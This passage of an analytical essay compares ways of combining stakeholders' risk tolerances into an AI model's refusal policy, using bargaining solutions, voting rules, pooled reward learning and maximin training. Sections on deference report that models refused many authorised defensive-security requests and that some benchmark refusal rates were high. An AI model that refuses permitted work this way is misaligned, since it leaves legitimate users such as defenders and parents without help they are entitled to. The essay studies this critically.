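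Suppose the third parties get 40% of the weight and the other four parties get 15% each. The geometric mean rises from 20.4 to 54. The median rises from 9 to 99, because the three parties with the lowest ratios now have only 45% of the weight. This change in the median happens all at once, when the third parties' weight passes one third. The geometric mean changes gradually, but even a small change can reverse a decision. If the third parties' weight fell from 20% to 18%, with the others sharing the rest equally, the geometric mean would drop below 19 and the model would answer the lock question.

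Someone has to choose the parties' weights. Dijkstra notes that they could reflect competence and experience, but also "political clout". Forman and Peniwati report Saaty's suggestion to derive them from factors such as expertise, past performance and effort, and ask who would judge those factors. If the parties judge one another, the developer needs weights to combine those judgments too.

Forman and Peniwati also describe Ramanathan and Ganesh's way out of this regress. Each party rates the importance of all the parties, and the developer looks for a set of weights that, when used to average these ratings, gives the same weights back. Forman and Peniwati object that this assumes a party's say in choosing the weights should equal its say in choosing the ratio. A regulator might be a good judge of who has relevant expertise without deserving a larger say in the ratio.

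How the developer divides the parties into groups also affects their weight. If it splits the third parties into burglary victims and their neighbours, and both groups state 999, there are six ratios instead of five. The geometric mean rises from 20.4 to 39, and the median moves from 9 to somewhere between 9 and 99. Splitting the users into more groups would have the opposite effect. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman warn that medians are vulnerable to people who vote under several identities, and an organisation can gain the same extra influence openly by sending two delegations. A developer should therefore set a total weight for each interest first, then divide it among the groups that represent that interest.

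## Bargaining and voting over error rates

A collective ratio matters only through the model that a developer trains with it. The parties could therefore skip the ratios and choose among the models the developer can build by comparing their rates of harmful outputs and wrongful refusals. A hospital that has never thought about its R may know that it can't use an assistant that refuses more than 9% of harmless requests. This also limits the discussion to pairs of error rates that the developer can achieve.

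### Mixtures of a strict and a lenient version

Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, describe a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. The developer can also deploy a lottery, which sends each conversation to one of the versions at random with fixed probabilities, as companies do when they test a new feature on some of their users. If a share x of conversations goes to the strict version, the rates in percent are

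harmful replies = 1 − 0.8x and refusals = 2 + 10x.

If two thirds of conversations go to the strict version, about 0.47% of replies are harmful and about 8.7% are refusals. A safety team that tolerates at most 0.5% harmful replies would accept this mixture but not the lenient version alone. A hospital that tolerates at most 9% refusals would also accept it, but not the strict version alone. The safety team needs at least 62.5% of conversations to go to the strict version and the hospital allows at most 70%, so both accept any share in that range.

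A regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%. To comply, the developer must send at least 87.5% of conversations to the strict version, which raises refusals to at least 10.75%. No mixture meets both the regulator's limit and the hospital's, so the developer has to decide which one to break.

A party with a cost ratio judges the same two versions differently. If 10% of requests are risky and the model should refuse all of those, the versions make the following errors in 10,000 requests.

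| Version | Harmful outputs | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 180 |
| Half and half | 6 | 630 |
| Strict | 2 | 1,080 |

Replacing the lenient version with the strict one prevents 8 harmful outputs and adds 900 wrongful refusals, or 112.5 for each harmful output prevented. A party wants the strict version for all conversations if its R is above 112.5, and the lenient one if its R is below that. No party's first choice is a mixture, because costs change at a constant rate as the strict version handles a larger share of conversations.

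A collective ratio has the same limitation. The arithmetic mean of the developer's ratio (R = 9) and the third parties' ratio (R = 999) is 504, which selects the strict version, while the geometric mean, 95, selects the lenient one. No collective ratio selects a particular mixture, because all mixtures are equally good at exactly 112.5 and any other ratio selects one of the two versions. The parties need another kind of rule to reach a compromise.

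### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

Bargaining theory supplies such rules. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs that the parties could achieve together and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. John Nash proposed in 1950 that a solution for two parties should meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: no other achievable outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
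- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of a party's payoffs does not change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties did not choose does not change the outcome, provided the disagreement point stays the same.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

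In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with monotonicity, which requires that if new options become available and one party's best possible gain stays the same, the other party must not end up worse off. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

For the developer and the third parties, let the disagreement payoff of each be the payoff from the version it likes less. Measured in wrongful refusals per 10,000 requests, the lenient version costs the developer 270 and the strict one 1,098. The third parties' costs are 10,170 and 3,078. If a share x of conversations goes to the strict version, the third parties gain 7,092x and the developer gains 828(1 − x). The product is

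7,092 × 828 × x(1 − x),

which is largest at x = 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same, because the third parties receive a fraction x of their largest gain and the developer a fraction 1 − x. Both rules therefore choose the half-and-half mixture, with 0.6% harmful replies and 7% refusals.

The ratios affect only the constants 7,092 and 828, which don't change where the product peaks. If the third parties stated 9,999 instead of 999, their constant would rise to 79,092 and the outcome would stay at one half. Bargaining thus avoids the choice of a common unit, which was a problem for the arithmetic mean, and removes the incentive to exaggerate. Its drawback, which the median shares, is that it ignores how strongly the parties feel. A developer with R = 112 would save the equivalent of only 4 wrongful refusals by using the lenient version for all 10,000 requests, yet it would still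 get that version in half of the conversations.

With more versions, the ratios matter again, but only a little. Suppose the developer builds a middle version with rates of 0.4% and 5%, which makes 4 harmful outputs and 450 wrongful refusals in 10,000 requests. This version gives the developer 74% of its largest gain and the third parties 81% of theirs. Nash's rule sends every conversation to it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sends 6% of conversations to the lenient version instead, which gives both parties about 76% of their largest gains. The third parties could cut that 6% to 1.6% by stating a ratio of 9,999, but no ratio would cut it below 1.1%.

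The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ more when there are more than two parties. At a break-even ratio of 112.5, four of the five parties in the lock example prefer the lenient version and the third parties prefer the strict one. If x is the strict version's share in a mix of the two, Nash's product is proportional to x(1 − x)⁴, which peaks at x = 1/5, the fraction of parties that prefer the strict version. The rates are then 0.84% and 4%. If the third parties split into burglary victims and their neighbours, the strict version's share rises to one third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same fraction of its maximum gain, so the share is one half in both cases. Splitting a group does not help under this rule, but a single party counts for as much as the other four combined.

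### What happens if the parties do not agree

The half-and-half result depends on an artificial disagreement point, since no single event would leave the developer with the strict version and the third parties with the lenient one. If the strict version ships when talks fail, any change would make the third parties worse off, so the outcome stays strict under either rule. Likewise, if the lenient version stays on the market when talks fail, the outcome is lenient. A coin toss between the two versions is a disagreement point that could occur, and it also gives one half.

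Failure to agree might also mean no release at all. If users have no other assistant, all 9,000 harmless requests then go unanswered, at a cost of 9,000 to both parties. The developer would much prefer either version to this. The third parties would prefer no release to the lenient version, which costs them 10,170, and they gain from a mixture only if more than about 16% of conversations go to the strict version. Nash's rule then sends all conversations to the strict version, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sends 94%. For most mixtures, the developer has more to lose than the third parties from a failure to agree, so it makes nearly all the concessions.

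Whoever controls the fallback (the disagreement point) therefore has great influence over the result. A developer that can release a model without anyone's permission can make the fallback the lenient version, while a regulator that can block a release can make it no release. The people whose homes are burgled usually have neither power, and a bargaining solution does not correct that.

Parties can also choose a fallback strategically. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers agents who cannot communicate but might still benefit from a compromise. The disagreement point could be what each agent would do when pursuing only its own aims, or it could be Nash's threat point, where each agent picks its fallback to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that bargaining from the threat point can produce worse outcomes than no compromise at all. A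 developer that threatened to release an even more permissive model, or a regulator that threatened to ban a harmless one, would be using its fallback this way.

Treutlein also shows that some of the parties can sometimes do better by leaving Nash's compromise and making their own agreement. For example, the developer and the professional users might sign a separate contract for the lenient version. For a published process, it seems safest to fix the disagreement point before anyone states a ratio and to choose one that no party can alter, such as the coin toss.

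### Breaking as few limits as possible

Teh and Goldberg ask each party only whether it would accept a proposed mixture, so they need neither cost ratios nor a disagreement point. A customer can check the proposal against its private test data without revealing them, and a regulator can assess it even if its standard exists only as legal text. The goal of earlier work with Choo was to find a mixture that every party accepts. When none exists, Teh and Goldberg look for the mixture that the fewest parties reject.

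In their example, this rule produces a tie. Any x between 62.5% and 70% satisfies the safety team and the hospital but not the regulator, while any x of 87.5% or more satisfies the safety team and the regulator but not the hospital. A developer would need a further reason, such as the regulator's legal authority, to choose between the two ranges.

In related work, Teh and Goldberg minimise an average of how far a mixture falls outside the parties' acceptable ranges. If the developer squares these distances before averaging, the best mixture lies midway between the two limits, at x = 78.75%. The rates are then 0.37% and about 9.9%, which break both the regulator's and the hospital's limits. Teh and Goldberg prefer counting because the total violation can be small even when many parties each fall just short of what they need. Counting suits limits that a party must meet to operate. If the hospital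 could accept 10% and had only hoped for 9%, the distance would be more informative.

Counting also gives parties a reason to claim stricter limits than they need. If the safety team claimed to need 0.3% as well, two parties would insist on at least 87.5% strict, and the hospital would become the only one to lose. The safety team would get a lower rate of harmful replies without giving anything up. The paper's guarantees assume that parties answer truthfully.

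Finding the best mixture of two versions is easy because each party accepts a range of x, and the developer only has to find a value that falls within the most ranges. The problem is still manageable for any small, fixed number of versions. When the number of versions can grow, Teh and Goldberg prove that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best result unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

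A developer with thousands of customers can't ask all of them, but it can question a random sample and find the best mixture for that sample. The sample size needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the population. The proven bound on that sample size is loose. For two versions, it requires about 200,000 parties to keep the number of extra rejections below 10% of the population with 95% probability. But in simulations with three versions and 500 parties, mixtures based on 120 random parties had, on average, fewer than 10 more rejections than the optimum.

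The guarantee depends on the random choice. With three or more versions, a procedure that consults only K of n parties without using randomness can end up with n − K more rejections than necessary. Suppose the developer always asks the same ten large customers, who all accept any mixture of versions A and B, and it deploys half of each. If everyone else accepts only A, they would all reject the mixture, although A alone would have satisfied everybody. Asking the same ten customers more questions would not have revealed this. In the simulations, this worst case occurred only when Teh and Goldberg constructed it on purpose, but a developer that consults only its own teams and biggest clients has no protection against it. A random sample of customers has a similar gap, because it can't include burglary victims who have no account.

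Lotteries also have a practical weakness, because the calculated rates assume that people don't react to the version they get. If the developer routes each conversation independently and sends a third of them to the lenient version, a burglar who opens five conversations has an 87% chance of reaching it. Even the lenient version refuses most risky prompts, but repeated attempts would still raise the share of harmful replies above 0.47%. Tying the version to the account makes repeated attempts harder, but it gives some locksmiths the strict version every time.

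### Voting on versions

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make the general case for using voting theory to combine conflicting judgments. They argue that developers already combine such judgments when they train on human feedback, usually without examining how. In their view, a deliberate method would give more people a say, catch considerations a narrow group might overlook, and make the result easier to accept. They also suggest voting on probability distributions over responses, since any single answer to a controversial question leaves something out.

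Social choice theory offers no single best voting rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must fail to respect unanimous preferences, let the collective order of two options depend on people's views of a third, or make one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the choice among rules with an example in which 23 voters rank three options.

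| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, because B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and elects B.

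A vote on how cautious a model should be is less likely to have this difficulty. For one kind of harm, the useful versions can be ordered from lenient to strict, and the parties' preferences over them are single-peaked, as they were for ratios. With an odd number of parties, this rules out majority cycles, and the median party's favourite version wins. Of the lenient, middle and strict versions above, the five parties would elect the lenient one, because professional users, general users and the developer all rank it first.

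Nash's rule would select the middle version for these five parties if each party's disagreement payoff were its payoff from the version it likes least. The middle version gives every party at least 70% of its largest possible gain, while the lenient version gives the third parties nothing. A majority vote counts only how many parties prefer each version, so the size of each party's gain doesn't affect the result.

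Cycles can return when versions differ in several harms at once. One version might be lenient about locks and strict about home addresses, and another the reverse, so the parties' preferences would no longer fit on a single scale from lenient to strict. The von Neumann winner can settle such a cycle. It is a lottery that no other option beats on average in majority comparisons. For the 23 voters, it chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. When one option beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always chooses it, so an outvoted minority gets no compromise.

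### The rule hidden in pooled comparisons

Most developers pool the labelers' comparisons and train one reward model on them, without ever holding a vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) refers to the "hidden ballot in the loss function" because this training merges conflicting judgments according to a rule that nobody chose.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that rule. The standard method fits a Bradley–Terry model, the same model that turns best-worst choices into scores. If the pairs are drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that a labeler prefers a given response to another.

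In the lock question, the ranking a model learns can depend heavily on which responses happen to be in the data. Suppose the five parties provide equal numbers of comparisons. Three want an answer and two want a refusal, so a model trained only on those two responses will rank the answer first. The developer then adds a third response, a refusal with a long lecture about crime. All five parties prefer a plain refusal to the lecture, and the two cautious parties prefer the lecture to an answer.

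| Response | Against the answer | Against the plain refusal | Against the lecture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal with lecture | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain refusal now has the highest reward, although no party's preferences have changed and three of the five still prefer the answer. Those three could reverse the result by falsely ranking the lecture above the plain refusal, which would lower the plain refusal's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

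Comparisons also don't show how large each party's ratio is. On the lock question, a party with R = 20 and a party with R = 999 both prefer the refusal, so their data look identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't always recover how the responses rank by average benefit. In their example, most users of a college application assistant come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while the minority who need the grants benefit greatly from hearing about them. Reward learning follows the majority's preference in this case. It ranks responses correctly by average benefit under some conditions, for example if people's disagreements vary in the same way for every response, but refusals of dangerous requests are unlikely to meet that condition.

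A closely related experiment used Anthropic's public data set of human comparisons. People had chosen the more helpful of two responses in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained three reward models and checked how often each preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving.

| Training data | Harmful response preferred | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
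|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lies between the other two on both measures. Its position presumably depends on the proportions of the two kinds of data and on which responses people compared, so whoever assembles such a data set is in effect choosing a level of caution without stating any R. The researchers also trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response, not just one, which reveals disagreement in the data. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two variants, and agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%.

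### Keeping the parties' preferences separate

The alternative is to record which party made each comparison, estimate a reward for every party, and combine the rewards with a rule the developer chooses. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory of this approach. In its example, half of the population values three responses at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. For the lock question, the responses could be a full answer, general advice on finding a locksmith, and a refusal. Each response wins half of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model scores all three the same, even though the second is a compromise.

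Zhong and colleagues study three welfare functions for combining the rewards. Utilitarian welfare is the average of the parties' values, Nash welfare is their geometric mean, and egalitarian welfare is the value to the worst-off party. Here, the utilitarian rule scores all three responses equally, while the other two score the compromise highest.

Nash welfare needs a zero point, and comparisons don't provide one because they depend only on differences between rewards. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep all values positive, and note that the choice of constant can change which model wins. Suppose both halves in their example value the compromise at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The compromise then wins, because the product of the values is 0.16 for it and 0 for the other responses. After adding 1 to every reward, it loses, because its product is 1.96 and each of the others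 has a product of 2. The constant has the same role as a disagreement point. Adding 0 puts the fallback at each party's least favourite response, and adding 1 puts it far below that.

The utilitarian rule has the same problem with units as the arithmetic mean. As in a discrete choice experiment, a party that answers more consistently gets larger reward estimates, so it influences the average more than a less consistent party with the same cost ratio. A developer could rescale the rewards, but would then have to decide which scale is fair.

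The main theorems bound how far the chosen model falls short of the best one when data are limited. The method assumes that the parties' rewards share some underlying structure, so comparisons from one party help to estimate another's rewards. To guard against estimation error, it scores each candidate model by the lowest welfare that is plausible given the data. The theory takes the parties and their weights as given and assumes that the parties answer honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose median-based method was described earlier, showed in 2025 that parties can gain by misreporting under this procedure. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Xiao and others that the reinforcement learning step can neglect some preferences even when the reward information is available. Choosing a fair welfare function therefore does not guarantee that the trained model will follow it.

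*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) builds a similar separation into a system for individual decisions. For each case, one model predicts the outcome of every possible action, and other models predict how each stakeholder would rate it on a scale from 0 to 1. The system can then apply any of several compromise rules, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and the plain sum of the ratings. The operator compares these rules on measures such as accuracy, profit and fairness, gives each measure a weight, and adopts the rule with the highest weighted total.

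The first case study used records from Lending Club, a lending company. A bank, an applicant and a regulator had different interests in whether to grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. Lenders can make two errors much like a chatbot's, accepting people who won't repay and turning away people who would. Strategies that served one stakeholder or aimed only at correct predictions did well on accuracy but treated groups less equally. More self-interested ratings made this conflict worse. Better predictions improved accuracy and profit for these narrow strategies but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared.

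The second study used data on home visits to young children, with a health-care provider, a policy maker and a parent as stakeholders. It showed how different rules spread the benefits of the visits across groups of families. In both studies, the researchers wrote the stakeholders' ratings themselves and added random noise. The results show that such a system can run and make trade-offs visible, but not that real banks, applicants or parents would accept its compromises.

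The final scoring step also requires someone to weight profit against fairness, which is the problem it was meant to solve. The system rescales each measure so that the worst strategy under comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the operator adds a strategy that loses a lot of money, the profit scores of the others move closer together and fairness has more effect on their ranking. The operator could change the winner by adding an option that nobody would choose, as the lecture did in the pooled data.

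### Bargaining between gradients

Navon and colleagues introduced a training method called Nash-MTL in 2022 that also uses Nash's solution, but with tasks as the players instead of people. It is designed for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks, each with its own loss. At every training step, each loss has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model would alter that loss fastest. The method looks for a shared update that maximises the product of the improvements in all the losses. The disagreement point is leaving the model unchanged.

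For two losses with gradients g₁ and g₂, the update goes in the direction that reduces both by the same proportion of their gradient's length:

update ∝ −(g₁/‖g₁‖ + g₂/‖g₂‖).

A developer could apply this method to one loss for harmful outputs and another for wrongful refusals. It would stop the loss with the larger gradient from dominating training, but it would ignore what the parties want. It would also cancel any ratio they had already agreed on. For example, multiplying the harmful-output loss by R = 99 makes its gradient g₁ 99 times as long, and dividing by ‖g₁‖ removes that factor. Scale invariance protects bargaining parties from one another's exaggeration, but here it makes the training weight ineffective.

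## Deferring to the most risk-averse party

A median or a majority vote can leave the third parties in the lock example with no influence, although their homes are the ones at risk. A developer could instead give special protection to the party with the most to fear from harmful outputs. Three different rules do this, and people often confuse them.

### Highest ratio, maximin and ceilings

Under the highest-ratio rule, the developer uses the largest R that any party states. Under maximin, the developer chooses, from the models it could build, the one under which the worst-off party does best. A ceiling limits how many harmful outputs a model may produce, and the developer chooses the model with the fewest wrongful refusals within that limit.

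With the five parties, the highest-ratio rule gives R = 999, so the model refuses whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.1%. When the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 1%, it refuses against the wishes of the other four parties. If 10,000 people send a question with a 0.2% chance of harm, the model turns away 9,980 harmless users to stop 20 harmful ones, or 499 harmless users for each harmful one.

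Maximin can lead to a milder setting because its result depends on how the developer measures each party's welfare. Take the developer (R = 9), the third parties (R = 999) and the three versions from the bargaining example. In 10,000 requests, the lenient version produces 10 harmful outputs and 180 wrongful refusals, the middle version produces 4 and 450, and the strict version 2 and 1,080. The table shows how the worse-off party fares under three measures. A party's share of its possible gain is 0% under the version it likes least and 100% under the one it likes best.

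| Version | Cost, if a refusal costs each party 1 | Cost, if a harmful output costs each party 1 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10,170 (third parties) | 30 (developer) | 0% (third parties) |
| Middle | 4,446 (third parties) | 54 (developer) | 74% (developer) |
| Strict | 3,078 (third parties) | 122 (developer) | 0% (developer) |

Maximin chooses the strict version under the first measure, the lenient version under the second, and the middle version under the third. The highest-ratio rule would also choose the strict version. A ceiling of 5 harmful outputs would select the middle version without using any party's ratio.

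### The argument for deference

The case for the highest-ratio rule has three premises: some harms are irreversible, the people who bear them never agreed to the risk, and a developer can correct excessive caution later. If all three hold, a developer that is too cautious loses some time, while one that is too permissive may do lasting damage to strangers.

The argument works fairly well for the burglary victims, but it is less convincing when refusing also does harm. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed some painkillers might ask how many tablets are dangerous, and so might someone considering suicide. Or a programmer who maintains a widely used program might ask for help patching a security flaw, and an attacker could learn from the answer how to exploit it.

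Irreversibility alone doesn't show which error is worse, because both answers and refusals can contribute to deaths. Suppose that one in 100 answers to a person considering suicide causes a death, and that one in 1,000 refusals to a parent fatally delays treatment. Someone who counts only deaths then has R = 10 and should want the model to answer if fewer than one in 11 of the people asking are at risk of suicide. If the risk from answers stayed the same, R would reach 999 only if about one refusal in 100,000 were fatal. In practice, the model has better options than a full answer or a bare refusal, such as immediately referring everyone who asks to a poison-control line.

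Irreversible harm also doesn't always justify waiting for better evidence. Waiting has extra value only if answering now limits the developer's later choices. Giving instructions for a new weapon does, because the answer can spread and later refusals can't recall it. Answering lock questions generally leaves the developer free to change policy. Suppose the developer thinks R is equally likely to be 1 or 31 and will find out in a month. The average is 16, below the break-even ratio of 19, so answering is the better choice this month, and the developer can still switch to refusing if R turns out to be 31.

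The premise about consent has a similar problem. Burglary victims never agreed to the risk, but neither did the child whose parent gets no answer or the people whose data is stored on an unpatched server. A defender of deference could reply that answering means the developer contributes to the harm, while refusing only leaves people where they would be without the assistant. That distinction has some force when the user can easily go elsewhere, but less when people rely on the assistant in an emergency or when the user is itself software.

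Borges, Price and Levinson (2026) report in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that models refused 43.8% of authorised requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of authorised requests for help analysing malware. Users who said they had permission were refused more often than those who did not. Borges et al. also point out that an automated defensive agent cannot rephrase a refused request or try again.

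However, fewer refusals would not necessarily make defenders much safer, because a model can answer every request and still point a defender to the wrong line of code. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Both kinds usually gave usable answers when asked to detect, classify or locate a vulnerability, and outright refusal was not the main source of lost usefulness.

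*SoK* (2026), a review of how language models find software vulnerabilities, concludes that restricting models delays the relevant capabilities by only months. It recommends that defenders run such models on their own code and deploy fixes faster. A delay of a few months still helps if maintainers use it to patch their software, but they lose part of that time if the model refuses their requests too. The review found no source that tested the proposed defences against attackers using language models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

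A developer can also weigh both sides explicitly. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) judges a request by its technical content, because malicious users can hide their intent. It considers how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how much the answer would benefit defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such help. It also considers technical complexity, which affects both harm and benefit. The highest-ratio rule counts the benefit to defenders only if the most cautious party has included it in R.

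The last premise is that developers can correct excessive caution. They can do so in the next model, but that doesn't help a parent whose question was wrongly refused last month. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, gives some idea of how quickly refusal rates can change. The rate fell from 80% of items for Claude Fable 5 to 41% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 64% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for Claude Opus 5.5. More than 99% of these refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. The later models were still far from lenient, and the figures don't show how many of the refusals were wrongful.

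To correct the ratio, the developer also has to notice that it is wrong. A burglary traced to an assistant may reach the newspapers, but a refused locksmith will probably leave without complaining. If the model refuses every lock question, the developer cannot learn from its logs how burglars would have used the answers. Without other evidence, such as police records or a small controlled trial, a developer that defers to the most cautious party may never learn that the ratio was too high.

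### Exaggeration, vetoes and mistakes

Under the highest-ratio rule, a party that wants the collective ratio to match its own has no reason to exaggerate. If it is the most cautious party, reporting honestly gives it the ratio it wants. If it is not, the result is already higher than it wants, and exaggerating can only raise it further. The rule belongs to Moulin's strategyproof family because, with all four fixed ballots at the top of the scale, the median of the nine numbers is always the parties' highest ratio. The third parties therefore gain nothing from the tactical figures that helped them under the arithmetic mean.

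The rule's main weakness is that a party unharmed by refusals can set R, however many others object. An agency whose superiors judge it only by the number of incidents may sincerely prefer an R of a million, and a competitor that wants the assistant to fail would prefer an infinite R.

In effect, any one party can veto an answer, even if all the others want the model to give it. Three locksmiths, two hospitals and a regulator cannot overrule one cautious organisation that wants a refusal. Adding a party can raise the collective ratio but never lower it, so whoever chooses the participants has great influence.

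The rule also magnifies honest mistakes. Suppose five parties would all settle on R = 30 with perfect information, but each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The highest of the five, which the rule adopts, will usually be around 108. With 100 parties it will usually be around 470, even though nobody has become more risk-averse, because a larger group is likely to include someone who overestimates the danger by more.

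### Limits on deference

The developer could keep the protection and avoid these consequences by deferring only on severe harms. It could use the highest ratio for weapons that might kill thousands and the median ratio for questions about locks. This is close to Anthropic's policy on the most dangerous tasks. It also fits the argument about waiting, because information about such weapons can spread until no one can take it back. The parties will then argue over which harms count as severe, but they may agree more easily because they can decide before anyone knows how a particular request will turn out.

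Another proposal is to defer only to parties with standing, meaning those who would suffer the harm themselves. This excludes the competitor and the agency that only fears bad publicity. But the child who needs treatment and the users of the unpatched program also have standing, and they have reason to fear refusals. The developer can't defer both to the people most exposed to harmful outputs and to those most exposed to refusals, so it still has to weigh the two groups against each other. Vetted access, which gives identified professionals a more permissive setting, would resolve some of these conflicts.

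A developer can also guard against a single mistaken or hostile party by adopting the second-highest ratio, which is 99 in the lock example. The model would then follow extreme views only if at least two parties held them. This is another of Moulin's rules, with three fixed ballots at the top of the scale and one at the bottom, so it still protects against exaggeration. However, if only burglary victims bear the harm and only one organisation speaks for them, this safeguard removes the influence that deference was meant to give them.

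### Maximin in training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to train a language model by maximin. It proposes a two-stage method for groups of people with different preferences. In the first stage, an algorithm sorts people into groups and learns a reward model for each. It assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each model on its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the second stage, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward at every training step and adjusts the language model to raise that group's expected reward.

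Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that training on a single reward leaves a gap between the resulting model and the best model for a particular group. The lower bound on this gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. In their experiments, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were the same size, but accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

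The main tests used the model Tulu2-7B and three data sets, each with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging from each group's point of view, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Data set and group | Single reward, groups 10:1 | Single reward, groups 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, larger group | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
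| First, smaller group | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Second, larger group | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Second, smaller group | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Third, larger group | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Third, smaller group | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from evenly split users, so the 1:1 column is a fairer comparison than the 10:1 column, against which the smaller group's gains look large. Compared with the 1:1 column, the smaller group gains between 2 and 8 percentage points, on only 50 test prompts. The larger group also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF in all three data sets. That would be surprising if the groups' interests were directly opposed, as they are when one party wants the lock question answered and another wants it refused. The results don't show how maximin would handle that kind of conflict.

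Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, connected maximin to the weighted sums behind an ordinary average. For any set of weights on the parties' rewards, a developer can find the model with the highest weighted average. That average can never be lower than the maximin value, because an average is never below its smallest component. A minimax theorem shows that one set of weights brings the two together:

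max over models of (lowest reward) = min over weights of (max over models of the weighted average).

Training by maximin is therefore the same as training on a weighted sum, except that the calculation sets the weights instead of a person. In the example with three versions, suppose the developer can also mix the versions and measures each party's welfare by its share of possible gain. Maximin then puts a weight of 0.76 on the developer and 0.24 on the third parties, which amounts to a collective ratio of 45, compared with 999 under the highest-ratio rule. The lenient and middle versions tie at a ratio of 45, so in this simple case the weights alone don't determine the mixture. Wang and colleagues avoid such ties by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model.

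They also warn that the parties' rewards need comparable units. If one party's reward is lower than everyone else's for every possible answer, that party is always the worst off and the others have almost no influence on the result. A party could cause this by reporting low satisfaction with everything. Wang and colleagues therefore put the rewards on a common scale first. This prevents one party from dominating by accident, but it doesn't establish that equal scores mean equal suffering.

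Their method, MPO, trains a separate model for each goal. Without further reinforcement learning, it then raises each model's probability for an answer to the power of that goal's weight and multiplies the results. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF on the model Qwen 2.5-7B, with the goals of being helpful, harmless and humorous. The figures below are each method's lowest win rate on any of the three goals. Reward Soups is a simpler method that gives the goals equal weights.

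| Method | Weak penalty for changing the model | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF is designed to protect the worst-off goal, but it did no better for that goal than equal weights did. This result comes from one test by Wang and colleagues, who developed the rival method MPO, and they tried only two penalty settings because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. With the weak penalty, MPO gave humour a weight of almost zero because the harmless model was already humorous enough. Maximin may therefore give no weight to a party whose interests are already protected by serving the others. In the same setting, MPO scored 53.1 on harmlessness, compared with 61.2 for the model trained on harmlessness alone. Maximin protects the worst-off party, which may not be the one that fears harmful outputs.

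### The ratio behind a ceiling

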